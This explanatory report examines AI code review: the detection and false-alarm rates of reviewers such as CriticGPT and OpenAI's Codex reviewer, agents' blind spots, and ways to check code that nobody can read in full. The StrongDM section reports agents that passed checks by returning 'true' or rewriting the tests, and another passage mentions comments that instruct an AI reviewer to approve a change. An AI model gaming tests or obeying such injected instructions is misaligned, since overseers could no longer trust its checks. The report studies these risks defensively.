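Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 defects, and an AI reviewer has a cautious setting and a thorough one. A person needs ten minutes to check each report.

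| Setting | Reports | Real defects | Detection rate | Precision | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15 | 12 | 60% | 80% | 2.5 hours |
| Thorough | 90 | 18 | 90% | 20% | 15 hours |

The thorough setting finds six more defects but takes 12.5 more hours, or about two hours per extra defect. That may be worthwhile for a payment system but not for a script that somebody will use once.

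Precision also falls when most of the code is correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on matched pairs of correct and faulty designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and a reviewer catches every faulty one. If it also rejects 2 percent of the correct changes, 85 percent of its rejections are justified, compared with only 16 percent if it rejects 59 percent of them. Five models tested in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also often judged that correct code failed to meet its requirements.

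### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early OpenAI experiment that compared code review by people, by an AI and by both together. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

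Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to their limited knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

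The researchers also used naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. These bugs are more realistic but also easier for people to find, since the collection excludes any that everyone had overlooked.

CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's. Their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added them, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

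The code was short and did not span multiple files, and the model is long out of date. The experiment is still useful because it measures separately how much a person adds to precision and to detection.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI later trained a reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding agent. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, it reviews every pull request inside the company and, as of October 2025, handled more than 100,000 outside ones a day. They deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for higher precision, because people stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want reports that make this quantity as large as possible:

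P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the earlier example, suppose catching a defect saves one hour, checking each report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. An average report from the cautious setting then saves a net 37 minutes (48 − 10 − 1), while one from the thorough setting loses two (12 − 10 − 4). If catching a defect saves ten hours, the thorough setting saves a net 106 minutes per report, and more time in total than the cautious setting. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can adjust how cautious or thorough it is through written instructions.

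Better information can improve both an AI reviewer's detection rate and its false alarm rate. When OpenAI let GPT-5 explore the whole project and run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the code change.

The deployed reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages do not measure precision, because an author can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also exclude defects that the reviewer did not comment on.

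OpenAI also tested the reviewer on known defects in human-written and Codex-written code. The reviewer found a larger share of the defects in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less computing time. This is close to the comparison that is missing for human reviewers. But the two sets of defects may differ in difficulty, and an earlier AI reviewer had found all of them before people confirmed them.

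The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer may share weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for this by comparing results on human-written and Codex-written pull requests. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Bugs that maintainers fixed

To estimate a detection rate, researchers need a list of defects that does not come from an AI reviewer. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) made one from the history of 20 open-source projects. With the help of AI systems, they identified 2,457 bugs that were in the projects' code on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A manual check of 100 entries rejected 12. The bugs were in code that the projects had accepted and that passed their tests, so they resemble the defects left for a reviewer to find after testing.

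Agents then searched the old code for bugs. When one agent examined a whole project in a single session, it found fewer than 1 percent of the listed bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the files into small groups and started a separate session for each. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8 percent, the most of the ten models tested. The ten did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. The task is also harder than reviewing a pull request, where the reviewer knows which lines are new.

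At most 8.1 percent of any agent's findings matched a bug on the list, but most of the others appear to be real bugs too. A panel of AI agents examined 100 findings from each of nine models and tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code. It confirmed about 85 percent of the findings on which it reached a conclusion. The researchers graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93 percent of the 131 cases in which both reached a conclusion.

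A valid bug may still not be worth anyone's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some of these may be important bugs that the maintainers don't know about.

The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bugs:

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
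|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| No code for a kind of input the program should support | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Appears only in a specific environment | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Requires someone to look at the output | 3.8% | 0.7% |

The Pytest bug that appeared only on computers using conda is an example of the third kind. The table compares the make-up of two lists and does not give detection rates. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the agents mostly inspected code, while a project's users run it on many different machines and see its output.

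### Rules that the code does not contain

A reviewer also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each on five Python functions with one planted bug per function. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification.

The first experiment used five textbook bugs, including a leap-year function without the century rule. Claude found all five every time, so it would probably have caught the archive's faulty function.

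In the second experiment, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or finance. Claude caught three of the bugs in all five runs, another in four runs, and one in none. The bug it never caught was the use of straight-line interpolation between interest rates where the market convention is logarithmic. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and said the calculation was correct.

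The third experiment used a new set of specialised rules and four AI tools. The table shows how many of the five runs found each bug.

| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification numbers of ships | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
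| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the fuel function, someone had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude missed the swap and stated the swapped times as the official rule. A person who read its review could become more confident in the faulty code.

The samples are very small. Repeated runs on one function mostly measure the same strength or gap in a model's knowledge, so 25 runs on five functions are closer to five observations than to 25. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test a hypothesis, so the results cannot show how common such failures are.

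In the second experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the conventions at first. Claude could compare the code with them, so Zietsman had to replace the comments with neutral ones. This suggests that telling a reviewer the relevant rules makes review much easier, provided that somebody knows the rules and thinks to write them down. Zietsman's ready-made tests caught every bug in all three experiments, but their author knew where the bugs were.

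### Does a second model help?

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026; not the Zhong of *ImpossibleBench*) found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code. In 94 percent of them, the agent was reviewing its own code. This is a reason to worry, because Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs shared failures.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts and programs that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Only a third of the items were code, and the records of Claude's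 reviews are incomplete.

A reviewer that edits the code can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 contest problems. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and returned either the original or a revised version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

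| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. Reviews of GPT-5.5's programs by either model helped, but neither review produced better results than Claude working alone. Here the strength of the author and the reviewer mattered more than whether they were different models. Patel and colleagues found that a reminder about edge cases improved some models' results but not others', so general instructions to look harder may not help.

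Repeating a review with the same model finds more bugs, because its findings vary from run to run. In PROBE, five runs of the model Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7 percent of the listed bugs, while an average run found 15.9 percent. But different models also tend to miss the same bugs, perhaps because some bugs are harder for every reader. Another model had an 87 percent chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, and a 5 percent chance of finding one that Luna never found. A second model therefore adds less than its average detection rate suggests.

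### Which comments do developers act on?

In real projects, researchers usually look at what developers do with an AI reviewer's comments. The answers differ widely because the studies count different things:

- Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how often someone marked an AI comment as resolved on GitHub, in 341 Python projects.
- Lin and colleagues classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 projects.
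- Zhong and colleagues looked at comments that proposed replacement code, in 300 projects, and checked whether the merged code had moved towards the proposal.

| Study | What counted | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | marked as resolved | 72.9% (Copilot), 67.2% (Cursor), 54.8% (Codex) |
| Trębacz and colleagues | author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
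| Zhong and colleagues | proposed code adopted | 16.6% |

A developer can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything. Developers also accept comments but never mark them as resolved, which Cynthia and colleagues found in 114 of the 470 discussions of unresolved comments they read.

Lin and colleagues' data cover only the 9 percent of CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply, and people may reply more readily when they disagree. Developers rejected 56.3 percent of the comments they answered. In a little over two fifths of these rejections, or about a quarter of all answered comments, the developers said the problem did not exist. Another two fifths or so of the rejected comments were valid but unwanted, for example because the developer had chosen a quick solution for a prototype. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

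In Zhong and colleagues' data, 56.5 percent of people's suggestions were adopted, a much higher rate than for AI reviewers. The gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects, with 53.7 percent adopted from people and 16.7 percent from AI reviewers. This may be partly because people propose code more selectively. They proposed code in 21 percent of the conversations they started, compared with 57 percent for AI reviewers.

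Cynthia and colleagues found that developers were most likely to resolve review comments that contained a ready-made code change, and less likely to resolve long ones. Developers could therefore give less attention to a long explanation of a subtle defect than to a small improvement they can apply with one click.

Studies of whole pull requests do not show that AI review leads to better decisions. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2 percent of the pull requests reviewed only by AI systems, compared with 68.4 percent of those reviewed only by people. The AI reviews may not have caused the difference, since maintainers may have ignored unpromising changes. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million pull requests and found that the involvement of AI agents was associated with faster decisions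 but not with better reviews.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus's proposal to let agents do most of the reviewing rests on three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost.
2. Having AI write the code and people review it is a dead end, because the reviews provide no real assurance and people cannot keep up with the volume.
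3. Human review now costs more than it is worth. It takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours at large organisations and delays changes, while better agents leave fewer defects for people to find.

The evidence for the first premise is weak on defects. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write patches, not how well they review them. The scores also count wrong patches that pass the tests, so they aren't evidence that agents catch the defects that tests miss. He also cites studies of AI review comments, but AI comments could be similar in quality to human ones and still find fewer defects.

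He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same review. In PROBE, only 57 to 63 percent of the findings from one run of a model appeared in another run.

The second premise has better support, since people miss many defects even in short programs and cannot carefully read 27 pull requests a day. But METR's maintainers showed that human review can be more than a formality.

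The third premise depends on what a person would find that an AI reviewer had missed. CriticGPT's results support Monperrus for short programs, where adding a person did not make the model's reviews more complete. In PROBE, which used larger projects, agents missed most of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. But people may have found many of those bugs by using the software, so the result does not show that a human reviewer would have caught them.

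Monperrus answers several objections, including that agents miss defects and that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. He proposes requiring agreement between several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and using specialised models for security. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of the defects and wrongly reject 10 percent of correct changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 12.5 percent of the defects, but at least one of them objects to 27 percent of the correct changes. If they all lack the knowledge needed to recognise a defect, as the four tools did with the diagnosis codes, requiring them to agree does not help catch it.

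He also wants agents to report when they are unsure, so that a person can step in. This works only if an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Claude expressed no doubt about the swapped fuel times, so such a system would not have alerted anyone.

An attacker could also hide instructions in a code comment telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers do not have this weakness. He answers the objection that only people can judge whether a change fits the overall design by arguing that reviews of individual changes rarely do this anyway and that it belongs in separate design reviews.

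The last objection is that laws and organisations expect a named person to answer for a decision. Monperrus would leave high-risk and regulated changes to people. For other changes, he would govern agents' approvals like any other automated check, and address ethical questions when people set the requirements and through monitoring after release. His reply covers when people should consider possible harm, but not who answers for an ordinary change that causes harm after only agents approved it. Under GitHub's current rules for its own agent, the user is responsible, even if another AI system read the code.

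## What should people check when there is more code than they can read?

People who are responsible for an agent's code may not have time to read it. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. The students in Akinola and Osofisan's experiment read between 95 and 445 lines an hour. At those speeds, reading the compiler once would take between 225 and 1,050 hours. Someone who read closely for 20 hours a week would need between 11 weeks and a year, and would still miss many of the defects.

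An ordinary team can have the same problem. Suppose five developers each review code for five hours a week. That is 12.5 percent of a 40-hour week, which is within the range Monperrus gives for large organisations. At 200 lines an hour, together they can read 5,000 lines a week. If their agents write 20,000 lines a week, the developers can read a quarter of the code, read four times as fast, each spend 20 hours a week reading, or have the agents write less.

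### Who does the extra work

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8 percent of 239 practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. They are apparently the same people Rahman and colleagues surveyed, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the paper, "reviewability debt" means the work left to reviewers when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. One respondent complained of submissions that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour.

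Practitioners widely expect this load to make reviews shallower. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort claims from blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory from them by hand. According to the theory, a higher load makes people read less deeply and lowers their motivation, so they find fewer defects. The researchers present this as a proposal for others to test. It is based on opinions, some from companies with products to sell.

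Their GitHub data are more encouraging. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1 percent of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Independent review is less common for agents' code than for people's if that developer counts as the author, but more common if the developer counts as a reviewer. Neither count measures how carefully anyone read the code.

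The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a recent example of the strain. In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-time reviewer of its memory management code, announced that he could no longer generally review patches outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes him blaming the volume of AI-generated patches. In the same week, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested that this volume might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

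Companies that sell developer tools also publish figures on workload and quality, which bloggers then repeat. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, mentions a rise of about 24 percent in incidents per pull request. This is a reason to investigate, but teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways, and pull requests may also be getting larger.

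### Four ways to use limited reading time

| Arrangement | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every change | faults that a knowledgeable reader can see in the changed lines | faults that depend on distant code or unfamiliar rules |
| Nobody reads, and the code must pass held-out scenarios | wrong behaviour in situations that the scenarios describe | situations outside the scenarios, and faults that leave the result unchanged |
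| People read only risky changes | faults in changes that the team has marked as risky | serious faults in changes that looked harmless |
| People approve the requirements and the evidence | violations of written requirements | wrong or missing requirements |

### A person reads every change

The compiler project LLVM accepts AI-written code only if the contributor has read and reviewed all of it before asking anyone else to. LLVM treats the contributor as the author, who is fully accountable and must be able to answer questions during the review. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. LLVM adopted these rules after a rise in AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

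LLVM's "golden rule" is that a patch should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers must spend reviewing it. The project calls a patch "extractive" if it is worth less than that. Maintainers can ask the contributor to justify the patch or make it smaller, and if nothing improves, moderators can lock the discussion.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a patch, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes that person responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code.

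Many other projects have similar rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement.

A maintainer cannot see whether a contributor has read the code. Even disclosure of AI use is hard to enforce. Linux kernel contributors are asked to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, but only about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits (recorded changes) in a recent development version had one, although developers believe AI use is much more common. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports an October proposal to drop the tag, which had not taken effect when the article appeared. Under the proposal, contributors would still be fully responsible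 for what they submit.

These rules probably help most by limiting how much code people submit, because people who read their own patches can't submit more than they can read. The rules don't make readers better at finding defects. For example, a contributor who doesn't know the century rule can understand every line of the archive's leap-year function and still defend it as correct.

### Nobody reads the code

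At the other extreme, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM where people must not write or review code. Agents work from specifications and revise the code until it passes the checks. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use.

The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test, and an agent can rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team therefore turned to what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, like held-out tests, and a language model judges the results.

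The team measures success as "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the software runs through each of 50 scenarios 20 times, and 970 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, so satisfaction is 97 percent. The 30 failures may be minor and spread over many scenarios, or they may include all 20 runs of the scenario in which a former employee tries to open a confidential file.

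StrongDM also built working replicas of services that its software depends on, such as Okta for logins and Slack for messages. The team can use them to run thousands of scenarios an hour and to cause failures that would be dangerous on the real service. This is an advantage over reading the code, because a reader can only guess how another company's service will respond. But if the replica accepts an expired login that the real Okta would reject, the software may pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

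A large number of runs can also give a false impression of certainty. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 passes would put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, but only if the runs were a random sample of real use. Running the same 50 scenarios 60 times each gives good evidence about those 50 situations and very little about any others. Keeping the scenarios hidden from agents also matters, as SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out tests suggests. If agents receive detailed results and revise until they pass, the scenarios gradually become visible tests.

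McCarthy reports no defect rates, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable its software is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a separate objection about accountability, because existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work, but nobody reviewed the code, wrote the test it passed or built the replica it ran against.

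### People read only the risky changes

A team can also save its reading time for changes that could do serious harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners expect this policy to reduce delays, whereas requiring a person to approve every change increases them. Osmani proposes a simple version in which a person must consider how an attacker might abuse any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, and the team must also run a security tool.

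Reviewers already distinguish between kinds of change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked them how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
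| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Parallel or asynchronous tasks | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The difference between the columns may be exaggerated, because the question about AI-written code always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation. The order of the rows is more informative. Few reviewers would rely on passing checks for security code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most would rely on them for new tests, although a weak test can miss defects in every later change that depends on it.

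A team has to judge how risky a change is before anyone has read it. File names and descriptions help, but they can mislead. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the change that wrote passwords to an error log was an ordinary user-registration feature. A rule that covered only the login code might have missed it.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests from agents and predicted, before any review, which would take the most effort to review. It used a model based on simple features such as file types and patch size. Maintainers who examined the 20 percent ranked highest would catch 69 percent of the high-effort pull requests, compared with about 20 percent if they chose at random. But effort is a poor substitute for risk. Ranking by effort could put a harmless documentation change that needs several rounds of comments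 above a one-line change to the invoice fee that charges thousands of customers the wrong amount.

A team can test its own rule by closely reading a random sample of the changes it has marked as low-risk. Let p be the share of those changes that contain a serious defect, d the chance that the reader notices it, and n the number of changes in the sample. If the reader finds nothing, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about

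3 / (n × d)

With 60 changes, the limit is 5 percent for a perfect reader and 10 percent for a reader who notices half of the serious defects. A clean sample of 60 is therefore weaker evidence when the reader misses defects, and the team needs an estimate of d, the share of serious defects the reader notices, to interpret it.

### People approve the requirements and the evidence

Sion and April want people to inspect what the code has to do and how to verify that it does it, instead of the code itself. They call the document that sets this out a Verification Contract. An agent can draft it, but a person has to approve it before any code exists, so that the agent that builds the program cannot change the requirements to fit what it built.

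Their example is a service that stores documents. One requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. The contract breaks this down into four claims that a test could disprove:

- The service returns no document to someone who has not logged in.
- No request by one user returns another user's document, whether the user opens it directly, lists or searches documents, turns to the next page of results or exports them.
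- The service rejects an expired login.
- It never returns a deleted document again.

The second claim shows why the detail is useful. A tester who has only the general requirement may try to open somebody else's document, see an error message and stop without testing the export function, which the agent could have left unprotected.

The contract also sets out the evidence the person will accept. In this case, a verifier separate from the builder must test properties over sequences of requests and fuzz the document identifiers. It must also run mutation testing on the access checks, and the tests must kill every mutant. Finally, the contract notes that the specification leaves open whether an administrator may read all documents.

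After the tests, the person receives a report instead of a single pass-or-fail result. In Sion and April's example, the report confirms that the software meets the document-access requirement but blocks the release because of a payment fault. A payment request timed out, the customer's software sent it again, and the service recorded two transactions. The report also lists simultaneous retries on several copies of the service as untested, because the test environment did not include them. The builder receives the request sequence that exposed the fault, but not the test itself, so it can't write code just to pass the test.

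A contract grows with the number of requirements, so it can stay readable even when there is too much code to read. But its reader has to notice missing requirements, which people are not good at. If the contract omits administrators, the report may show that a program meets every requirement even though it locks out the staff who need access. In Sion and April's experiment on seeded defects, none of the AI verifiers asked about administrators.

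The proposal itself is still untested. The verifiers in that experiment worked directly from the specification and produced no contracts or reports. Sion and April say that researchers still need to find out whether such a report leads to better release decisions than ordinary test results do. Someone with 27 pull requests to approve could skim the contracts too.

### Formal proof

For critical requirements, Sion and April suggest replacing tests with formal verification where the code allows it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program satisfies a precise specification for every input. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to choose test inputs or rely on a reader to stay attentive.

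For the leap-year function, the specification could be:

`is_leap(y)` is true exactly when y is divisible by 4, and y is either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400.

An attempt to prove this for the archive's faulty function would fail, and a suitable tool could give 1900 as a counterexample. If somebody instead wrote "exactly when y is divisible by 4" as the specification, the proof would succeed, but the function would still be wrong for 1900. Proof removes the risk that an untested input breaks the specification, but it can't correct a mistake in the specification itself.

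A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. The agent's password check for Django returned the right answer, but its response time revealed which usernames existed. A proof that the answer was always correct would have succeeded despite this leak. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the surrounding system, such as how another service behaves.

Proof is most attractive when the specification is much simpler than the code. LLVM's policy gives an example of a good contribution that includes a proof from Alive2, and calls the proof a strong signal of value and correctness. Alive2 checks whether optimised code still behaves as the original did. Because the old code serves as most of the specification, nobody has to write down everything the program should do. The same approach suits restructuring that should not change behaviour, where reviewers' trust in AI-written code dropped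 most. It does not detect errors that were already in the old code.

### Planting defects to measure a check

Published detection rates come from other people's programs and reviewers. A team can estimate its own rate by planting defects in a copy of its code and giving the copy to a reviewer who does not know where the defects are.

Suppose the team plants 20 defects, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 35 real ones. The reviewer's detection rate for planted defects is 14/20, or 70 percent. If the rate is the same for real defects, the 35 are 70 percent of the total:

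35 / 0.7 = 50

About 50 real defects existed, and 15 remain.

The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted defects, a reviewer who finds 14 could have a true detection rate from about 48 to 86 percent, which would leave between about 6 and 38 real defects. The estimate is also accurate only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer finds 70 percent of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, 35 real defects remain, more than twice the estimate.

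A team can make the planted defects realistic by reintroducing defects it has fixed in the past. To measure what reading adds to testing, it can plant only defects that the tests miss. If a reviewer finds 3 of 20 such defects, reading adds little. The same method works for an AI reviewer. Mutation testing automates this for test suites, at least for defects that are small changes to existing code.

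### Comparing two reviewers

People can estimate how many defects the code contains, without planting any, by comparing the defects that two reviewers find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two people review the same code separately. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50 percent. If that rate holds for all the defects, the second reviewer's 10 are half of the total, so about 20 existed:

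12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same defects. If the program also contains ten defects that neither reviewer has the knowledge to recognise, their lists don't change and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and 14 defects remain unseen. The estimate is also too low, to a lesser degree, whenever some defects are harder than others for both reviewers, because both find the easy ones and the large overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

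The estimate is especially likely to be too low with two AI reviewers, because they tend to find and miss the same bugs, as PROBE showed. It will also be too low if the reviewers discuss the code before they finish. If one person looks only for security faults and the other only for wrong calculations, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

With counts this small, a slightly different overlap also changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of 4 instead of 6 would raise it to 30 defects, with 12 unseen, and an overlap of 8 would lower it to 15, with 1 unseen. Before calculating the estimate, the team has to remove false reports and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same defect. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that few defects remain.

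### When to read less

Reading a change is worth the time if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the change has a defect after passing its tests, d is the chance that the reader finds it, L is the loss it would otherwise cause, and c is the cost of reading. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that nearly 5 percent of older agents' patches were wrong although they passed all the project's tests. If a reader would find 40 percent of such defects and needs half an hour, reading pays for itself when a missed defect costs more than 25 hours of work on average (0.5 / (0.05 × 0.4)). The calculation leaves out other benefits of reading, such as knowing the code well enough to repair it later.

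Several kinds of evidence would justify reading fewer changes:

- Held-out tests, written from the specification by someone who has not seen the code, keep passing.
- The tests catch most of the realistic defects that the team plants.
- Close reading of a random sample of unread changes turns up few serious defects.
- The team has shown that it can notice a bad change quickly and undo it.

A team has to collect this evidence again when it switches agents, because the share of wrong code that passes depends on which agent wrote it. The evidence also applies only to similar changes, so a year of trouble-free layout changes is weak evidence that the first change to the payment code will be correct.

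Security-sensitive code can be unsafe even if it rarely fails in ordinary use. If a program leaks a file on one request in ten million, normal users may never notice, but an attacker will look for that request and repeat it. Changes to such code need fuzzing, tests that the program refuses what it must refuse, and a person who thinks about how someone might abuse the feature. If the team can state an access rule precisely, a formal proof that the code enforces it may be worth the effort.

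Code that can delete data needs extra checks because undoing the code does not bring back the data. Suppose an agent converts the archive's dates to a new format and drops every record whose date it cannot read. The tests pass because the converted dates are all correct. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted AI-written database changes to come with a trial run and a plan for reversing them. Staff could run the archive's conversion on a copy and compare the number of records before and after. Before the real conversion, they should also restore a backup once to make sure it works.
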